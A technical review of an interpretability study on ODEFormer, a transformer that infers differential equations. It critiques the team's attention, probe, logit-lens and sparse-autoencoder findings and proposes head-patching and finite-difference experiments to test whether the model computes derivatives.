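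The evidence from the decoder is better because it comes from an oscillating system with two variables, whose maxima and minima occur partway through the trajectory. Cross-attention head 12 in decoder layer 5 attended to the extremes of both variables together, and head 4 in layer 6 separated the two variables. These heads do seem to respond to the shape of the curve. Because they are in the decoder, the team could also have projected their outputs onto the formula tokens, but did not.

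On very steep sigmoids, ODEFormer's predictions failed and the attention maps showed only noise. The training data may explain this, because the researchers discarded 90% of trajectories that barely changed over their last quarter, which would include many steep sigmoids. Rounding to four digits also hides the slow start of a steep fall. Values above 0.99995 all become 1.000, so the curve seems to stand still and then drop, which a well-behaved autonomous equation can't produce.

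### A heavily attended point about 60% along

In many cross-attention maps, nearly every output token attended to the same measurement. With random subsampling of the input turned off, this was always the point about 60% of the way through the input, such as point 15 of 25, regardless of the system or its number of variables. The team calls it the MAT point, for "mostly attended to".

The team distinguishes this point from the attention sinks they also found in ODEFormer because it stayed bright in value-weighted maps, and they conclude that it transfers information the decoder needs. However, if the point supplies nearly the same long vector for every trajectory, it acts as a constant and carries no information about the particular equation. Comparing the point's OV output across trajectories would show how much of that output varies.

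The encoder has no position embeddings, so it receives no direct information that a measurement is the fifteenth. It does receive the time, which always runs from 1 to 10. Point 15 of 25 evenly spaced points falls at time 6.25, and the 60% point of a longer trajectory also falls close to 6.3, so the model may be attending to a particular time. An analyst could check this by putting 20 of the 25 measurements between times 1 and 4. Point 15 would then fall at about 3.2, and if the model attends to time 6.3, its attention would move to a later point.

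Time alone can't explain where the attention goes. When the team changed the value at the MAT point by more than about 0.05, the attention moved to one of two other points that had already received extra attention. But the pattern holds across systems with very different values at this time, so the point may have lost attention because it no longer fitted its neighbours. If so, the encoder compares nearby measurements, which it would need to do to estimate a slope. Shifting the whole curve by the same amount would test this, because each point would still fit its neighbours.

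### What the probes found

#### Slope

Linear probes on the encoder's activations predicted the time of steepest slope well, but not the size of that slope. The team suggests that the probes had too little data, or that the model stores a number's digits and exponent separately.

The successful result is weak evidence that ODEFormer calculates a derivative. A logistic curve is steepest when it is halfway to its limit, and the input contains both the times and the values. The project's report acknowledges that the position and width of the steep region can be found without calculating derivatives everywhere.

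The formula also depends more directly on the size of the slope than on its timing. Shifting a logistic curve later in time leaves its equation unchanged, because the equation doesn't contain $t$. Dividing by the initial value does make the coefficients depend on the starting point, so timing still matters indirectly. The size of the slope, on which the probes failed, is therefore the most important quantity for the derivative hypothesis.

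The failure could still come from the choice of target. If the rescaled time is $\tilde t=at+b$ and the rescaled variable is $\tilde x=x/x(t_1)$, where $t_1$ is the first measurement time, the slopes are related by

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=a\,x(t_1)\,\frac{d\tilde x}{d\tilde t}.$$

(The ODEFormer paper gives the reciprocal of this factor, apparently by mistake.) The encoder receives only the rescaled curve, so if the starting value or time range varied, a probe trained to predict slopes in the original units would have to predict a factor missing from its input. Predicting the logarithm of the rescaled slope would be a fairer test, and would also avoid jumps in the digits when the exponent changes.

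#### Quality of fit

To look for the comparison step, the team trained probes to predict the $R^2$ of the final equation. The probe on the fourth decoder layer did best, though the team had expected the last layer to. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the actual scores, but it never predicted an $R^2$ below about 0.68. The team sees little evidence that the model represents $R^2$ linearly.

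Most of the test equations had scores close to 1, which gave the probe few bad fits to learn from. A correlation of 0.75 would be respectable on a broader set of examples, but it wouldn't show that the decoder compares formulas, because the probe could predict a poor fit by detecting that the trajectory is hard to fit. Predicting $R^2$ from the raw measurements would show how much of the correlation trajectory difficulty explains.

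#### Types of equation and eigenvalues

Other probes distinguished $dx/dt=ax$ from $dx/dt=ax^2$. Their accuracy rose through the encoder and was almost perfect throughout the decoder. Yet ODEFormer reached an $R^2$ of 0.5 on only 40% of the exponential examples. The model can contain information about the type of equation and still produce a poor formula, perhaps because it gets the constants wrong.

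The team also considered systems of the form

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=\alpha x+\beta y,\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=\gamma x+\delta y .$$

The team tested whether ODEFormer infers the eigenvalues of the coefficient matrix, which determine whether the system grows, decays or oscillates, before it works out the coefficients. They generated 10,000 systems and kept the 2,732 that ODEFormer fitted with an $R^2$ of at least 0.9. Probes predicted the eigenvalues less well than the coefficients, and the team found no early layer where they predicted the eigenvalues better.

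This is some evidence against the eigenvalue hypothesis, as the team says, but using a linear probe biases the test against that hypothesis. With $\alpha=\delta=0$ and $\beta=1$, the eigenvalues are $\pm\sqrt{\gamma}$. A linear probe can't calculate a square root, so it could read $\gamma$ perfectly and still fail on the eigenvalues. That the eigenvalues have no early advantage is more informative than their lower overall accuracy.

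### When the sign appears

The team applied the logit lens to exponential growth and decay, whose equations differ in the sign of one coefficient. For both, the top token at decoder layer 6 was "+". For decay it changed to "−" at layer 8, while for growth it stayed "+". (These layers count from zero within the decoder.)

The team attributes the initial "+" to a bias from training data in which most numbers were positive. This is plausible, since d'Ascoli and colleagues draw their constants from a positive range and represent subtraction as multiplication by a negative number. But the logit lens can also be biased towards a token regardless of the input. Averaging the layer-6 reading over many different trajectories, at the same step of the formula, would show how much of the preference for "+" is independent of the input.

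The change at layer 8 suggests that components in layers 7 and 8 push towards "−" on decaying curves, but the lens can't identify the heads responsible. The team noticed heads that attended from the largest value to the smallest or the reverse, and considered them key to the sign. Comparing those values would be a reasonable way to find the direction of change, but a derivative isn't necessary because every rescaled curve starts at 1, so a single later value shows whether it has risen or fallen.

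The team also concluded that most of the information about the sign lies in what it calls logit 389, which became more active from layer 6 on. However, it saw no immediate difference between its plots for growth and decay, and a logit that behaves the same way in both cases can't indicate the sign.

The lens gave a less clear result for the coefficient's digits, with probability still spread over several tokens in the last layers. Neighbouring tokens such as `4999` and `5000` give almost the same equation, so a spread over them doesn't necessarily mean that the model is uncertain about the coefficient's approximate value. Adding up the probability over a range of values would measure its confidence better.

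### Sparse autoencoders and OV matrices

The team trained sparse autoencoders on ODEFormer's activations, hoping to find features for derivatives or other mathematical concepts. Some features were active only for certain families of equations, but the team found no general rule for them. The most active features didn't form interpretable patterns along the trajectories, and they stayed nearly the same across very different systems. Features active on every input probably describe what all inputs have in common. Ranking features by how much they change between two equations would be a better way to find a feature for slope.

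The team then altered the residual stream and MLP activations, but the generated solutions stayed stable even under severe changes. They suggest that the important processing may happen in the attention layers or in the decoder, which they had not yet studied with autoencoders. Attention layers alone can't explain the result, because an encoder head's output can reach the decoder only through the encoder's residual stream. The changes may have left the relevant directions intact, or the code may have altered activations that the model no longer used.

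Beam sampling could also hide the damage. If an intervention spoils 49 of 50 candidates, the software can still pick the good one by comparing all 50 with the real measurements. A simple check is to replace the encoder's entire final output with that from another trajectory. If the intervention works, the decoder should then write the other trajectory's equation.

The team also multiplied the output and value matrices in each encoder layer. The diagonal of the product was strikingly negative in all four layers, and more negative in later ones. The team calls this self-inhibition and wonders whether it helps to form the MAT point, which appears over the same layers. The team also reports that the diagonal is negative across different systems, but this isn't additional evidence, because the matrices are weights, which don't depend on the input.

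"Self-inhibition" describes the effect only if a position attends to itself. Suppose a head's OV matrix is roughly $-c$ times the identity. Adding its output to the stream gives

$$x_i+a_i\approx x_i-c\sum_j A_{ij}x_j .$$

If the head attends evenly to all positions, it subtracts a multiple of the trajectory's average. If it attends to the previous measurement and $c=1$, the result is $x_i-x_{i-1}$, the kind of difference used to calculate a derivative. So the negative diagonals could be relevant to the team's main hypothesis.

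The OV product for a whole layer doesn't yet support the idea that ODEFormer subtracts values at neighbouring times, because it adds up the OV matrices of 16 heads, which attend to different places. The analyst would have to find a single head that has a negative OV diagonal and attends to neighbouring times. The vectors are also embeddings of number tokens, so subtracting one from another may not give a vector that represents the difference between the numbers.

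### Tests of the derivative claim

The team changed residual and MLP activations but reported no ablation of any single head, so the published findings can't show whether head 7 affects the equation ODEFormer outputs. Single-head ablations should be practical, because ODEFormer is small and the team released a version of its code adapted for interpretability.

#### Ablate and patch head 7

Because head 7 is in the encoder, the test has to change the head's output and then rerun the rest of the model. A suitable pair of trajectories would be two logistic curves that start at 5% of the same limit, with initial growth rates close to 1.5 and 3. The curves are steepest at rescaled times of about 3.0 and 2.0, respectively.

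1. Check that the model writes formulas with the same structure for both curves, differing only in their coefficients.
2. Give the decoder the same partial formula each time, and record the logits of the two possible coefficient tokens, such as `1500` and `3000`.
3. Run the slower curve with head 7's output replaced by its output on the faster curve, and measure how far the logits move towards the larger coefficient.
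4. Repeat this with each of the other 15 heads in the layer.
5. Replace head 7's output with its average over many curves, and measure the loss of accuracy.

Recording logits avoids the problem of the software picking a good candidate after the intervention. If head 7 supplies the slope, patching it should move the coefficient in the right direction, and by more than patching most other heads. A small effect wouldn't rule out head 7, because other heads might supply the same information. The analyst should therefore also patch groups of heads.

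*Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers* (2025) used a similar procedure in a model trained on modular arithmetic. It patched one decoder head at a time, replacing the head's result vector with its value from another prompt, then selected the heads whose patching changed the output distribution most and patched them all at once. The last layer's heads together were enough to match the full model's accuracy. Kalnare, Kitharidis and colleagues (2025) patched both individual heads and individual time steps in a transformer that classifies time series. Patching head 7 at individual time steps in ODEFormer would show whether its output matters most at the steep part of the curve.

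#### Separate slope from value and curvature

Head 7 might instead be attending to curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. On a logistic curve, curvature is zero at the steepest point and equally strong at its two peaks, which lie $1.32/(AB)$ away in time on either side. With $AB=8$ and 50 measurements between times 1 and 10, the points of greatest slope and greatest curvature are less than one measurement interval apart, so attention to either would look like attention to the steep region.

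Gentler curves with different shapes would distinguish between the explanations. The three equations below all have a limit of 1 and use only operations in ODEFormer's training data.

| Equation | Steepest at | Curvature strongest at |
|---|---|---|
| $dx/dt=x(1-x)^2$ | 33% of the limit | 12% |
| $dx/dt=x(1-x)$ | 50% | 21% and 79% |
| $dx/dt=x(1-x^4)$ | 67% | 89% |

A head that follows slope should attend most to the points in the second column, and one that follows curvature to those in the third. A head that responds to values halfway to the limit should stay at 50% throughout. The analyst should start the curves at different values, so that the steepest point doesn't always come at the same time.

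Simple oscillations are less suitable because the model receives a derivative as part of its input. A harmonic oscillator, written as a pair of first-order equations, has position and velocity as its two variables, and velocity is the derivative of position.

#### Compare the probes with finite differences

A finite-difference estimate calculates the slope at one point from its neighbours:

$$\frac{dx}{dt}(t_i)\approx\frac{x_{i+1}-x_{i-1}}{t_{i+1}-t_{i-1}} .$$

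For the logistic curve with $A=B=1$, the values 0.2 time units before and after the steepest point are 0.4502 and 0.5498. The estimated slope is 0.0996/0.4 = 0.249, and the true slope is 0.25.

To test whether the encoder calculates derivatives, an analyst could train a probe to predict the slope at each measurement from the encoder vector there. The analyst would compare it with two baseline probes, one given only the raw time and value at that point and one also given the finite difference. The training set needs many different equations, so that the value alone doesn't determine the slope. If the encoder calculates derivatives, the first baseline should do poorly, and the encoder probe should improve from layer to layer and approach the accuracy of the second baseline.

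Adding noise would help identify the method of calculation. With 5% noise on each measurement, the estimate above would have a typical error of about 0.09, more than a third of the slope. Methods that smooth the curve first have smaller errors. d'Ascoli and colleagues used finite differences of several orders, with and without smoothing, for the methods they compared with ODEFormer, and these could serve as baselines. If the probe's accuracy falls with noise as a particular baseline's does, that would suggest the model uses a similar algorithm, although several algorithms could lose accuracy at the same rate.

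#### Project the decoder heads onto the sign tokens

At the step where the model writes the coefficient's sign, an analyst can measure each decoder head's contribution to the logit of "−" minus that of "+". Layers 7 and 8 together have 32 self-attention heads and 32 cross-attention heads. Suppose one head contributes +1.2 on a decaying curve and −1.1 on a growing one, while another contributes +0.8 on both. The first helps distinguish the two cases, while the second only adds a constant bias toward "−". For a cross-attention head, the analyst can also divide the contribution among the measurements it attends to.

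The placement of normalisation could complicate this. According to the paper, ODEFormer follows the standard architecture of Vaswani and colleagues, which normalises the stream after every addition. If the released code does the same, the analyst has to freeze all the later normalisations and apply them in turn to the head's output. For a cross-attention head in layer 8 of a 12-layer decoder, that means 11 normalisations. Leaving them out could change the ranking of the heads and the signs of their contributions.

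The next step is to patch the leading heads between growing and decaying curves. If the top token changes from "−" to "+", that would confirm a mechanism by which ODEFormer chooses a sign. It would not show whether the heads read a slope or just compared a later value with the first.

### Later work

The team planned to validate its results and find out whether ODEFormer uses a finite-difference scheme, but appears to have published nothing further by December 2026. The closest later study is van Breda and Acar's search for circuits in NeSymReS, a model that doesn't need to estimate derivatives because its data already pair inputs with outputs. Their search method could still work on ODEFormer, whose encoder has only 64 heads and 4 MLPs.

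*DDOT* (Chang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "derivative-directed" transformer with two decoders for the same task as ODEFormer. It would make a useful comparison, though its design doesn't show whether ODEFormer computes derivatives. If the same probes found slopes easily in DDOT but not in ODEFormer, it would be harder to blame the negative result on the probes.
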